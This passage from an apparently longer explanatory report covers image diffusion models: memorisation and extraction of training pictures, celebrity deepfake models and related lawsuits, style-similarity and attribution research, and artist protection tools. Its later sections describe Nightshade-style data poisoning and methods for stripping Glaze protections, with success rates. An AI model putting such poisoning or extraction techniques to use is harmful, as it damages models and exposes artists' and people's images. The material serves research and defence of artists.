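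They also compared diffusion models with GANs, an older kind of image generator. Two ready-made diffusion models reproduced 232 and 301 CIFAR-10 images in a million attempts, while five GANs reproduced between 49 and 150. This may be because a diffusion model learns by reconstructing the training pictures, whereas the generating part of a GAN never receives them and learns only from another network's feedback on its output.

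### Copying in other models

Models besides Stable Diffusion 1 and Imagen also copied training images. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, recovered training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney v4, with far less computation than Nasr and colleagues had needed. Some newer systems still produced copies even though their developers had removed duplicates. Webster describes a type of copy called a template verbatim, which reproduces most of a training picture exactly but changes part of it. The sofa may well be one of these. A hundred advertisements with the same sofa and different prints are not exact duplicates, so software that removes duplicates could keep them all, and the model would still train on the sofa a hundred times.

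More recent research has mostly tried to find copies with less prior knowledge. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier methods needed help such as known captions or access to the training set. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes a method that works on models that don't take prompts, which had seemed harder to attack. Neither gives a copying rate for the generators in use in late 2026, and the old rates may not apply to them. Larger models can memorise more, as Imagen did, but developers have also changed their data and captions.

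Personalised models are a separate risk because they train repeatedly on a few pictures. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) shows how to recover training pictures from fine-tuned models shared online. Safeguards that work during generation don't prevent this recovery if the attacker has the full weights. An illustrator who publishes a model of her own style may therefore be giving away some of the unpublished drawings she trained it on.

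### What the copying rates mean for style

The experiments show that Stable Diffusion can store a small number of its training pictures well enough to reproduce them. Its file is too small to hold the whole training collection, as Ogbogu Kalu, who trained the Hollie Mengert model, said. It has room for less than two bytes per image in the full English set.

The rates are almost no guide to style imitation, because both groups excluded style. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced an easily recognisable likeness, but the image's distance from even the nearest training images was above 0.3, twice the limit for a copy. Similarly, a model could make ten thousand pictures in Marren's style without producing a near-copy of any of her paintings, and the measured rate of memorisation would be zero. A low rate therefore doesn't refute an artist's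 complaint of imitation, and a convincing imitation isn't evidence that the model has stored the artist's pictures.

For very famous works, copying a style and copying a picture overlap. Somepalli and colleagues tested about 20 classical and contemporary artists with prompts that named a painting and its painter, and often got a recognisable version of the painting. In other cases, the output matched only the style. Museums, shops and fans have put many reproductions of Munch's *The Scream* online, so the training data contains it many times. Most paintings by a working illustrator have far fewer copies, and a model is probably much more likely to learn that illustrator's style than any one picture.

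### Characters that appear without their names

Somepalli and colleagues also asked for Hokusai's *Great Wave off Kanagawa* and then gradually shortened the prompt. Even when only the words "painting" and "wave" were left, the pictures had the structure of Hokusai's wave.

Characters can appear in the same way, because captions may pair a character with words other than its name. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 pictures whose captions mention a fox and a yellow raincoat, and 900 of them show Marren's fox. The prediction with the smallest average error for that description looks very much like her fox. Guidance then exaggerates whatever sets the description apart from other prompts, so the generated fox may resemble hers even more closely.

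The best-known real example is Nintendo's Mario, whom generators tend to produce when asked for a plumber in a video game. Few other plumbers appear in video games, so the description is almost as specific as his name. A request for "a cartoon dog" is much less likely to produce one particular character, because the training data contains many different cartoon dogs.

A list of blocked names can't prevent this. Users may also copy a character without knowing it. Someone who has never seen Marren's books could type a description of a fox, get her character and print it on a birthday card. The film studios that have sued over generated characters are in a better position than she is, because almost everyone recognises their characters.

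### Models of real people

Users who want images of a particular person usually use a model trained on photographs of that person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that by December 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them 14,908,183 times. Four in five were LoRAs. Uploaders described many of the models as trained on as few as 20 photographs.

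Of the 100 most popular models, 97 depicted individual women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Forty-six were of people from film and television, such as Emma Watson and Scarlett Johansson, 25 of musicians, 14 of performers in adult films and 13 of internet personalities. Together, the 100 models had about 1.4 million downloads, less than a tenth of the total.

Some of the people depicted in the other models were not well known. More than 1,000 models had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. One account had posted 975 models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one.

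Hawkins and colleagues then hand-labelled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and FLUX models from Civitai and Hugging Face, using names and descriptions and leaving out models with few downloads. They judged about 2,080 to be models of identifiable people, of whom 96% were women. Such models made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion models and 29% of the FLUX models. Uploads of celebrity models also jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1. The researchers think its better pictures and cheaper training were responsible, which is plausible, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

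These figures measure supply better than use. One download can lead to no pictures or to thousands, and one person may have downloaded many models. The researchers also couldn't count models that people trained for themselves or shared privately.

#### How the sites' rules changed

At the time of the study, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it showed. Hawkins and colleagues still found nearly 200 models of real people on the site, and none of the models they examined mentioned consent. Civitai's rules were looser. It banned suggestive pictures of real people and let anyone ask for the removal of their likeness, but it did not clearly ban the models themselves. An uploader could therefore post a model that could make sexual images, as long as the sample pictures on its page were not suggestive.

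Civitai enforced some rules well. It forbade photorealistic models of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found none. It later extended its restrictions to adults with a 2025 ban on models of real people.

### Sexual images without consent

Many of the models in the study were evidently meant for making sexual images of women without their consent. About 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", and a few descriptions stated their purpose more openly. The true share of models meant for such images could be much higher, because uploaders had good reason to be discreet. Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models, for ethical reasons, and nobody knows how many such images people have made at home.

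Hosted services have had the same problem. From late 2025 into early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter many photographs to show women and children in bikinis or less. Several countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Britain, responded with investigations or temporary bans, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). xAI merged with SpaceX in 2026 and is now called SpaceXAI.

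#### The suit against SpaceXAI and Stability AI

In March 2026 three young women from Tennessee brought a class action against xAI in a federal court in California. They alleged that somebody had used the company's technology to turn photographs of them as minors into sexual images. In July they amended the complaint to add two plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, and a second defendant, Stability AI. According to Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, the suit seeks damages and an order for better safeguards on behalf of two nationwide classes, one against each company. The claims include negligence, defective design, and violations of federal laws on child sexual abuse material and trafficking.

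The allegations against the companies differ because one runs a service and the other published weights. SpaceXAI received the requests and made the pictures on its own computers. The complaint alleges that one man used Grok to make about 7,000 images from a single childhood photograph, and that the company sent the authorities only one report about them, without the internet address that would have helped identify him. It also alleges that the company failed to respond when investigators asked for that information.

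Stability AI had no such records to hand over. The complaint alleges only that the app one offender used relied on its models. The plaintiffs therefore concentrate on what the company did before release. According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, they claim that Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion knowing that its training data included child sexual abuse material. Researchers at Stanford reported in 2023 that the underlying web data contained some. Version 2 had a strict filter on sexual training images, but the plaintiffs say the company later removed it to win back users who had complained.

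Stability AI told NPR that it was "categorically wrong" to suggest safety was not a top priority, and that the company had put robust safeguards in place.

The history of version 2 is probably the plaintiffs' best argument, because it shows the company knew how to make a model less capable of producing sexual images. But it doesn't show that the same filter would have prevented the images in this case. Other people can retrain an open-weight model on whatever the developer left out, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that developers can't completely prevent such retraining. The court may have to decide how responsible the developer is when somebody else built the app and another person misused it.

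#### Other suits over Grok

In January 2026, women brought a separate class action against xAI over sexual deepfakes on the social network X (Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026)). In September a judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). In Britain, a member of parliament has sued over fake images of her made with Grok. Musk's company filed its defence in November (Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026)).

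### Laws on likeness

When Hawkins and colleagues wrote their study, various US states had rules on sexual deepfakes, but no federal law banned making them. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including computer-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act deals with publishing, so sharing a LoRA of an actress does not break it, and neither does making a sexual deepfake of an adult and keeping it private. Minnesota has gone further by banning the "nudify" apps that produce these images, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis Discussing xAI Grok Child Safety* (2026).

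Other proposals cover a person's likeness whether or not the picture is sexual. The NO FAKES Act, which members of both houses of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, proposed a federal right for people to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. In June 2025 the Danish government announced a plan to amend its copyright law so that people could demand the removal of realistic imitations of themselves, with an exception for parody and satire. Both proposals would cover a fake photograph of Marren at a café table, but not a picture of a harbour in her style.

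## How imitation is measured and traced to its sources

When a model produces a tram in the style of Ilse Marren, who never painted one, software can't confirm the imitation by looking for copied parts, as it can with the sofa from an advertisement. Researchers have instead tried to measure the resemblance numerically. They have also tried to identify which training pictures an output came from, which is a different and much harder problem.

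### Comparing styles instead of subjects

When software compares images by their vectors, the result depends on which differences the network that made the vectors has learned to ignore. A common training method is to blur a photograph, shift its colours or turn it grey, and teach the network to give every version nearly the same vector. The network learns to recognise a dog in any light, but also to disregard colour and texture, which make up much of a painter's style. CLIP learned from captions, which mostly name subjects, so it has a similar bias. Given a generated painting of a dog in some artist's style, it tends to retrieve other pictures of dogs.

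Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, in *Investigating Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, trained a network with the opposite priorities, the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD). To build the training set, they searched the captions of LAION's 12 million highest-rated images for 5,600 names of artists, media and movements, dropped names that occurred too often to mean much, and removed duplicate images. This left 511,921 images with 3,840 different tags. Verma and colleagues used CSD for their imitation thresholds.

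Training started from CLIP's weights and combined two tasks. The network had to give similar vectors to images that shared a tag, such as two paintings by the same artist, and to two versions of one image. These versions differed only by flipping, rotation and resizing, which don't change colours or brushwork.

The usual score is the cosine similarity of two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

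Here a · b means multiplying the vectors position by position and adding up the products, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are their lengths. CSD's vectors have 768 numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the average vector of Marren's paintings is (3, 4, 0) and the generated tram's is (4, 3, 0). Both have length 5, so the score is (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96. A photograph of a harbour with the vector (0, 3, 4) scores only 12 / 25 = 0.48, although it shows her usual subject. With a network trained to recognise objects, the photograph could easily score higher than the tram.

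After looking through generated images for 96 artists, Somepalli and colleagues suggested that a score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent and one above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. They did not test this hypothesis.

One test measured how well CSD finds paintings by the same artist. It used 80,096 works by 1,119 artists from WikiArt, and for each of 16,006 paintings it looked for the closest match among the others. The match was by the same artist 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a CLIP network of the same size and 25.9% for the filter correlations that Gatys and colleagues had used for style transfer. A random guess would be right about once in a thousand tries. CSD's lead over CLIP is fairly small, perhaps because CLIP already carries much information about style, or because artists repeat their subjects, which helps both networks.

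Generated pictures were much harder to match. For 4,000 images that Stable Diffusion 2.1 made from prompts naming only an artist, the training picture CSD ranked closest had that artist's name in its caption in 24.5% of cases. When the prompt also asked for a dog, this fell to 4.9%, compared with 2.3% for CLIP. Some of these failures came from the captions and the generator rather than from CSD. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024), a longer version of *Investigating Style Similarity*, warns that many captions leave out the artist, so some correct matches counted as errors. The generator also didn't always follow the prompt, and produced cottages and streams when asked for a woman in the style of Thomas Kinkade.

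### Asking a classifier to name the artist

A similarity score needs a cut-off, and any particular cut-off is hard to justify. Casper, Guo and colleagues avoided this problem in *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (2023) by testing whether a classifier would assign an imitation to the right artist. They chose 70 living artists who publish or sell their work online and had more than 100 images in LAION's data. They then generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the prompt "Artwork from" followed by the artist's name. CLIP picked the best match for each picture from 73 labels, which were the 70 artists and three general descriptions such as "Digital Artwork".

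CLIP picked the right artist 81.0% of the time for the original 70 artists and 81.2% of the time for the 250 artists with the most images in the data. When 70 random names replaced the original artists' names, it was right only 8.6% of the time.

One weakness is that Stable Diffusion 1 uses CLIP's text encoder, so the generator and the CLIP model that judges its images share associations with each artist's name. CLIP could therefore match an image to an artist even if it doesn't look much like the artist's work. To check this, Casper and colleagues took one real work by each artist, the top result of an image search, and compared it with the imitations. For 63 of the 70 artists, the real work was significantly closer to imitations of that artist than to imitations of the others. But when they paired real works with artists at random, about 16 of the 70 still passed, although a test this strict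 should have let almost none through. The likely reason is that the ten imitations of each artist resemble each other, so a real work that happens to resemble one will tend to resemble them all. The gap between 63 and 16 is still good evidence of imitation.

In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) first asked which artists have a distinctive style. They reasoned that an artist has one if a classifier can identify who made a set of that artist's paintings it hasn't seen before. Their tool, ArtSavant, draws on about 91,000 works by 372 WikiArt artists with at least 100 works each. They trained a small network, DeepMatch, on 80% of the works and tested it on the rest.

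DeepMatch classified single pictures by artist with 72.8% accuracy. The researchers counted an artist as recognised if DeepMatch matched at least half of the artist's test pictures to the right name, and 89.3% of the artists met that threshold. Palma il Giovane did not, because his work is very close to that of other Italian Renaissance painters.

A second part of ArtSavant, TagMatch, describes each picture with terms from a list of 260 and looks for combinations that only one artist uses. For Salomon van Ruysdael, it found the combination of boats, Dutch influences and smooth texture. TagMatch identified only 61.6% of the artists, but a lawyer could show a jury the terms and the matching pictures. However, these combinations mix style with subject matter, such as boats.

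Moayeri and colleagues then had three open-weight generators make pictures from the titles of real paintings and the artists' names. On average, DeepMatch recognised 20.2% of the 372 artists from these pictures. For 16 artists, it matched at least three quarters of the pictures to the right name. Most of the 16 were as famous as Monet, but they included two living artists, Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka.

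The 81% and the 20% are compatible because they come from different tests. Casper and colleagues scored single images, each matched against 73 labels. Moayeri and colleagues scored artists, and half of an artist's images had to be matched to the right name out of 372. DeepMatch was also trained on real paintings, so it may perform poorly on generated ones. The 20% doesn't mean the other four artists in five are safe from imitation, because a customer who wants something like a Marren for the living room doesn't need a picture that a classifier would attribute to Marren rather than to any of 371 other painters.

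### How well people judge style

People also disagree about style, so human judgement is an imperfect standard for these scores. Somepalli and colleagues showed 30 untrained people a painting and asked which of four others was by the same artist. They answered less accurately than seven of the eight networks tested. The exception was a network built to detect copies.

Experts agree only moderately on the style of an artwork. In *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (2026), six art historians assigned styles to 50 works, and their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was similar on an easier task in *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026), in which 30 people studied reference works by five artists and then chose the artist each generated picture resembled most. Two people gave the same answer 68.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.592.

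Artists can judge imitations of their own work in more detail. For *The Art That Poses Back* (2026), Dinu, Mihail and colleagues asked twelve contemporary artists for three works each, had ChatGPT make pastiches of them, and asked the artists to grade the pastiches. These matched the originals much better in colour and texture than in composition and concept. Hollie Mengert said something similar about the model trained on her illustrations. The researchers recommend reporting several measures together because a single score would hide this difference. In a follow-up, *Back to Back with a Copy* (2026), they used five measures and found that a newer image model made more varied pastiches that were closer to the originals in meaning.

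Newer automatic judges do better than older ones, but not well enough to replace people. In *StyleJudge*, Lokesh, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a small vision-language model two examples of the intended style change before it scored a new picture. Across ten styles, such as mosaic and impressionist, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.291, compared with 0.168 for CLIP similarity and 0.041 for the filter correlations of Gatys and colleagues. A correlation of 0.291 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ratings. Some of the rest may be due to the raters' inconsistency, because only one person rated each picture, and all three raters were project members with no formal art training.

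*World Editing* (2026) tested whether CSD, which Lokesh and colleagues did not test, could judge if new textures fitted the art style of a video game. CSD scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while another measure, TPIPS, scored 0.66. Game textures differ greatly from the paintings CSD learned from, so this result is a warning about using CSD on other kinds of images more than evidence about its use for artists.

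### Where style scores break down

The most thorough check of CSD on artists comes from Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*. Frochte reasoned that a high score can be evidence for one artist's style only if that artist's works are closer to each other than to anyone else's. The test for this is the discrimination gap:

g = w − c

Here w is the median cosine similarity among an artist's own works, and c is the median similarity between those works and the works of the closest other artist. For the Japanese painter Kawanabe Kyōsai, w is 0.449 and c is 0.534, so the gap, w − c, is −0.085. His works are typically more similar to Tōshūsai Sharaku's than to each other.

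The gap was negative for 20 of 89 artists. Each artist had only 10 to 27 works, so most of the individual cases are uncertain, and the overall rate is more reliable than the list of names. Using other averages instead of the median gave counts between 13 and 31 artists.

Telling apart artists of the same school is the hardest problem. CSD scored Isaac Levitan's landscapes as closer to Ivan Shishkin's than to each other, and it also confused Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau. Frochte tried several corrections and four networks, and none removed the overlap. If two painters really do look alike, the most anyone can conclude from a picture is that it imitates their school, so the overlap need not be a fault in the score.

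**Artists who work in several styles** are hard to match when software averages all their works into one vector. Suppose Marren's harbours have the vector (1, 0) and her fox illustrations (0, 1). Even a perfect imitation of a harbour has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the average of the two, below the suggested threshold of 0.8. Comparing the imitation with her ten closest works, as Verma and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem. Training labels cause a related problem because, according to *MegaStyle* (2026), CSD learned to treat all pictures with the same artist or movement tag as one style, even when they differed a lot. *MegaStyle* introduces a new network trained on more consistent groups of images.

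Differences in technique can have the same effect, because an artist's prints may look more like another artist's prints than like her own oil paintings. Choosing reference works in the matching technique solves this problem.

An image in a generic style scores high for every artist who shares that style. Suppose a glossy fantasy painting scores 0.70 for two artists, one with dozens of near neighbours in the same style and the other with hardly any. The score is much stronger evidence of imitation for the artist with few neighbours. Frochte's correction subtracts each vector's average similarity to its nearest neighbours, which puts the more distinctive artist ahead. Together with a larger input image, it raised accuracy at telling whether two works were by the same artist from 0.891 to 0.911, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

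These failures carry over to generated pictures. Frochte used four text-to-image models to imitate eight artists. The intended artist had the highest score in 88 of 95 pictures for the four artists with a positive gap, but in only 1 of 92 for the four with a negative gap. Even when Frochte trained a LoRA on the work of an artist with a negative gap, at least 85% of the pictures scored closer to the competitor. Evaluations commonly average CSD scores over many artists, and therefore mix meaningful numbers with meaningless ones.

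### Resemblance and cause

Similarity scores measure only a model's output, so they can't show why it fails to imitate an artist. CSD detected Greg Rutkowski's style in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 but hardly at all in those from 2.1. Somepalli and colleagues later came across a report that Stability AI had excluded his work from the training data for 2.1, which they considered consistent with their result. Emad Mostaque had denied filtering artists and blamed the new text encoder. The low scores are consistent with either explanation.

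A high score is just as ambiguous. A model might produce an image very like a Marren because it trained on her paintings, or on those of her teacher or her followers, or because the user described the knife marks and the black-green shadows. Her paintings caused the output if the model would not have made it without them. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) defines influence in the same way. Training images are influential for an output if a model retrained from scratch without them can no longer produce it. Estimating this influence is called training-data attribution.

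Nobody can afford to retrain a large model for every possible set of missing pictures. Researchers have found two ways around this.

### Attribution with customised models

Adding an influence is easier than removing one, so Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, trained Stable Diffusion a little further on a single object or a few pictures in one style, much as DreamBooth does. They knew these pictures had influenced the results because they had added them. They made more than 18,000 models this way and generated over 4 million images.

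One test of attribution methods mixed the added pictures with a million LAION images and measured the share of added pictures that each method ranked in its top ten. Ready-made image networks found 19% to 55% for objects, but only 17% to 23% for styles. Further training on this kind of data raised the best results to about 60% for objects and 28% for styles. These results are far better than chance, but the methods still missed most of the pictures behind a style.

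The test is also easier than the real problem, because a picture that a model has just trained on repeatedly has far more influence than one picture among billions. When Wang and colleagues trained models on 1,000 unrelated photographs instead, their benchmark results predicted a method's performance less accurately.

### Attribution by unlearning

The method that Wang and colleagues published in 2024 runs the question backwards. Making the model forget each training image in turn would take far too long, so the program makes it forget the generated picture instead. It changes the weights to raise the error on that picture, with a penalty on changes that would damage everything else. Changing only the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers worked best. The program then checks which training images the model handles worse than before. The score of a training image z for a generated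 picture ẑ is

τ(ẑ, z) = L(z, θ₋ẑ) − L(z, θ₀)

where L is the usual training error, θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₋ẑ for the weights after forgetting. If the error on one of Marren's harbours rises from 0.100 to 0.104, its score is 0.004. An unrelated photograph should score close to zero.

The researchers checked the method on a small model trained on 118,287 captioned photographs. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 highest-scoring photographs, retrained the model from scratch, and measured how much worse it reproduced the picture. The next table also includes later results from *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025). In the table, DINO is a general-purpose image network, and errors are in thousandths.

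| How the images to remove were chosen | Time per picture | Rise in error, 500 removed | Rise in error, 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | none | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Similarity in DINO | 12 milliseconds | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Unlearning (2024) | 2.28 hours | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Improved unlearning (2025) | 2.28 hours | 5.8 | 10.7 |
| Fast search (2025) | 19 milliseconds | 5.3 | 9.4 |

Removing random photographs raised the error by 3.5, since every retrained model comes out slightly different. After subtracting that, removing the 500 photographs picked by plain similarity raised the error about 60% as much as removing the 500 picked by the 2024 method. With 4,000 photographs, the figure was over 70%. So resemblance is a fairly good clue to cause, at least for everyday photographs. Unlearning may have a larger advantage for artists' styles. On 20 customised Stable Diffusion models, it did about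 as well as the best similarity search at tracing objects and much better at tracing styles.

Unlearning is slow, however. Checking one picture against 118,287 photographs took 2.28 hours, and at that rate checking it against 400 million would take over ten months on the same processor. The 2025 version trains a network to predict the slow method's ranking, so that a quick search can replace the slow method. Wang and colleagues applied this version to Stable Diffusion 1.4, but retraining that model was too expensive, so they could check only whether the fast method agreed with the slow one. On this model, the slow method's rankings depended heavily on how captions were worded, so a painting with an uninformative caption may be ranked too low.

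### Credit and pay for each image

Services typically charge 5 to 10 cents for an image, and the fast search would add very little to that cost. A service that kept its training data could probably show users a list of pictures that likely influenced an output. Dividing money among artists would be harder, because none of these methods measures what share of an image each artist is responsible for.

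The fast method predicts only how the training images rank, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this loses information about how much each one contributed. If Marren's ferry ranks first, it could merit most of the artists' share or a millionth of it. The 2023 method gives percentages, but they estimate the probability that a picture was among those added to the model.

Scoring pictures one at a time can also understate the influence of similar pictures. Suppose Marren painted the ferry twice, almost identically. Removing either version changes little because the model still has the other, so both may get low scores even though together they matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues note that their method can miss such interactions. An artist with a consistent style could lose most from this, since the model learns roughly the same thing from all her pictures.

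The standard methods also do not separate style from subject. The shape of the tram in Marren's style may come from thousands of photographs of trams, and the owners of those photographs could rank above her. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) separates influence on the subject, the style and the background, but its tests on Stable Diffusion used models that the researchers had fine-tuned on chosen training sets.

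An artist who disputed a payment would have little chance of checking it, because most attribution methods need both the model's weights and its training images. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) compares small patches of images instead of using the weights, but it still needs the training images. It describes attribution without access to the model as an open challenge.

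Paying contributors from a common fund may be more practical. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) estimates how much each data contributor adds to a model's overall properties, so a company would not have to divide the price of every picture. A company could also pay an artist whenever a prompt contains her name. This would be easy to audit, but it would pay for requests rather than influence, and Marren would get nothing from users who describe her style or upload one of her paintings instead.

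## Protecting artworks by altering their pixels

Attribution and pay both require cooperation from whoever holds the training data. An artist who can't count on that can alter her pictures before she posts them, so that a model trained on them learns her style badly. Researchers call such an alteration a protective perturbation, and ideally viewers don't notice it.

### How a small change can mislead a model

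The artist posts an altered picture x̃ instead of the original x. Both are long lists of numbers, and δ is the list of differences between them. Most methods limit every difference to the same size:

x̃ = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every position i

This ε is a limit, not the random noise in the training formulas. An ordinary image file stores each pixel's red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. A pixel with the values (20, 60, 45) in one of Ilse Marren's black-green shadows could become anything from (12, 52, 37) to (28, 68, 53).

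Random changes of this size would make the picture slightly grainy and probably have little effect on training, so the software searches for the changes that mislead a model most. The search resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. At each step, the program runs the picture through the model, works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would mislead the model more, adjusts the value slightly that way, and pulls back any change that exceeds the limit. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) used 100 steps of 1/255 each in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* Even a small picture has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so tiny changes can add up to a large effect.

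### Glaze and methods that raise the training error

The best-known tool is Glaze, which Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago released in March 2023. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, explain how it shifts a picture's style as far as the model is concerned. To protect Marren's ferry, the program first chooses a target style that is clearly different from hers, such as cubism. It uses Stable Diffusion to repaint the ferry in that style. Then it adjusts the pixels of her original until the model's encoder gives it a latent close to that of the cubist version:

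min over δ of ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Here Φ is the encoder, T is the target style and Ω(x, T) is the repainted picture. LPIPS uses a trained network to score how different two pictures look to people, with 0 for identical pictures. Glaze limits this score instead of the change to each pixel. The second term is zero until the score exceeds the limit p, and α sets how heavily any excess counts.

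The repainted ferry picture has the same boat, gulls and horizon as the original, so most of the change affects style rather than subject. Earlier tools for hiding faces from recognition software changed everything at once and worked poorly against image generators. A model trained on Marren's protected pictures should learn to associate her name with a mixture of her style and cubism.

A second group of methods has no target style. They choose δ to make the denoiser's training error on the picture as large as possible:

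max over δ of L(x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where L is the usual training error. Anti-DreamBooth, which its developers designed to prevent fake pictures of people, works this way. Tang, Krinsky and Bharati (2025), in *StyleProtect*, tried to concentrate the effect on style. They generated pictures from prompts that combined five objects with 30 artists' names, and compared how strongly each of Stable Diffusion 1.5's cross-attention layers responded to the object and the name. Some of the middle layers responded more to the name. Their program trains only the four layers with the largest difference to reproduce the artist's style, while it changes the picture to make that training fail.

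### Nightshade

Glaze is meant to stop someone from training a model on 10 or 20 pictures by one artist who has protected most of them. Nightshade, from the same group, is meant to damage a general model for everyone who uses it. An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog and has a correct caption, but its latent resembles that of a cat picture. If enough such pictures enter the training data, the model starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. The same can happen to a style, such as cubism.

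Altered pictures could disrupt a model trained on them because even a huge training collection has relatively few pictures for most words. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) examined the captions of 600 million LAION images and found that more than 92% of the nouns each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images. They attacked 121 objects and styles in four models, measuring success with a CLIP classifier and ratings from 185 people. The attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 altered pictures and more than 84% of the time with 200. It also affected related words, so an attack on "fantasy art" changed the results for "dragon". After 250 separate attacks, SDXL could no longer make meaningful pictures of anything.

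These numbers make the attack look easier than it would be against a company training a large model from scratch. Three of the four models were already trained, and the researchers updated them with 100,000 new images, so 100 altered pictures made up about a thousandth of the new data. They trained the fourth from scratch on a million images, with an average of 2,260 clean pictures related to each word. The number of altered pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean ones. At a ratio of 100 to 2,260, spoiling "fantasy" in the 600-million-image collection would take about 12,000 altered pictures, all aimed at that word. Marren could not make that many alone, but a large group of artists could.

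### The artists' ratings and the downloads

To test Glaze, Shan and colleagues trained models on protected and unprotected work by four current artists and 195 historical ones. They asked artists to compare imitations of 13 of these artists' work with the originals and rate how well the protection had worked. Without Glaze, 4.6% of the ratings were "successful" or "very successful". With Glaze's changes limited to 0.05 on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, 93.3% were. That share fell to 87.2% when three quarters of the artist's pictures were unprotected, and stayed above 85% when the researchers tried to remove the changes.

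The raters may have judged the tool generously, since they came from artists' professional networks and most artists surveyed wanted to use it, but that can't explain much of the gap between 4.6% and 93.3%. The raters also counted an imitation as a failure if it was simply a bad picture, which seems reasonable, since nobody would pay for it.

The researchers also asked 1,156 artists whether they would post protected versions of their own work. More than 92% were willing at a limit of 0.05, and nearly a third at 0.2, where the changes were plainly visible. Many already accepted some loss of quality by posting small or watermarked pictures.

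People had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023. Zhao later put the figure at five million in the first 21 months, and the total has since reached almost seven million, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. Nightshade passed 250,000 downloads in five days (The Week's *Nightshade*). These figures count downloads, so someone who installs each new version is probably counted several times. Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* lists version 2.2 as current. The group also runs a free web version for artists who work on phones or tablets.

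### Tests by people trying to get past the protection

The first serious attempt to remove Glaze's changes was a method called IMPRESS. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) replied that IMPRESS had little effect for artists who weren't famous enough to be in the original training data, and criticised its evaluation.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues designed the study in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) with these objections in mind. They chose five historical artists and five contemporary ones who were unlikely to be well represented in the training data. They protected 18 pictures by each artist with Glaze, Mist (a similar tool) or Anti-DreamBooth, then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them, either directly or after cleaning them with ready-made image software. Crowd workers compared pictures from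 these models with pictures from a model trained on the artist's unprotected work. For each of ten prompts, five people chose the better picture, and five chose the one closer to the artist's style.

People would choose the imitation made from protected art about 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly. With the best single cleaning method, they chose it more than 40% of the time for the median artist, whichever of the three tools was used. The rate was about the same for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), which addresses the main objection to IMPRESS.

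Glaze did poorly even when nobody cleaned the pictures. Raters preferred the imitation from protected art 30% of the time, whereas the tool's own evaluation implied 10% at most. This is probably because Hönig and colleagues used a common training program with slightly different settings from the one in the original tests. This may be the most worrying result in the study, because artists can't control which program an imitator uses.

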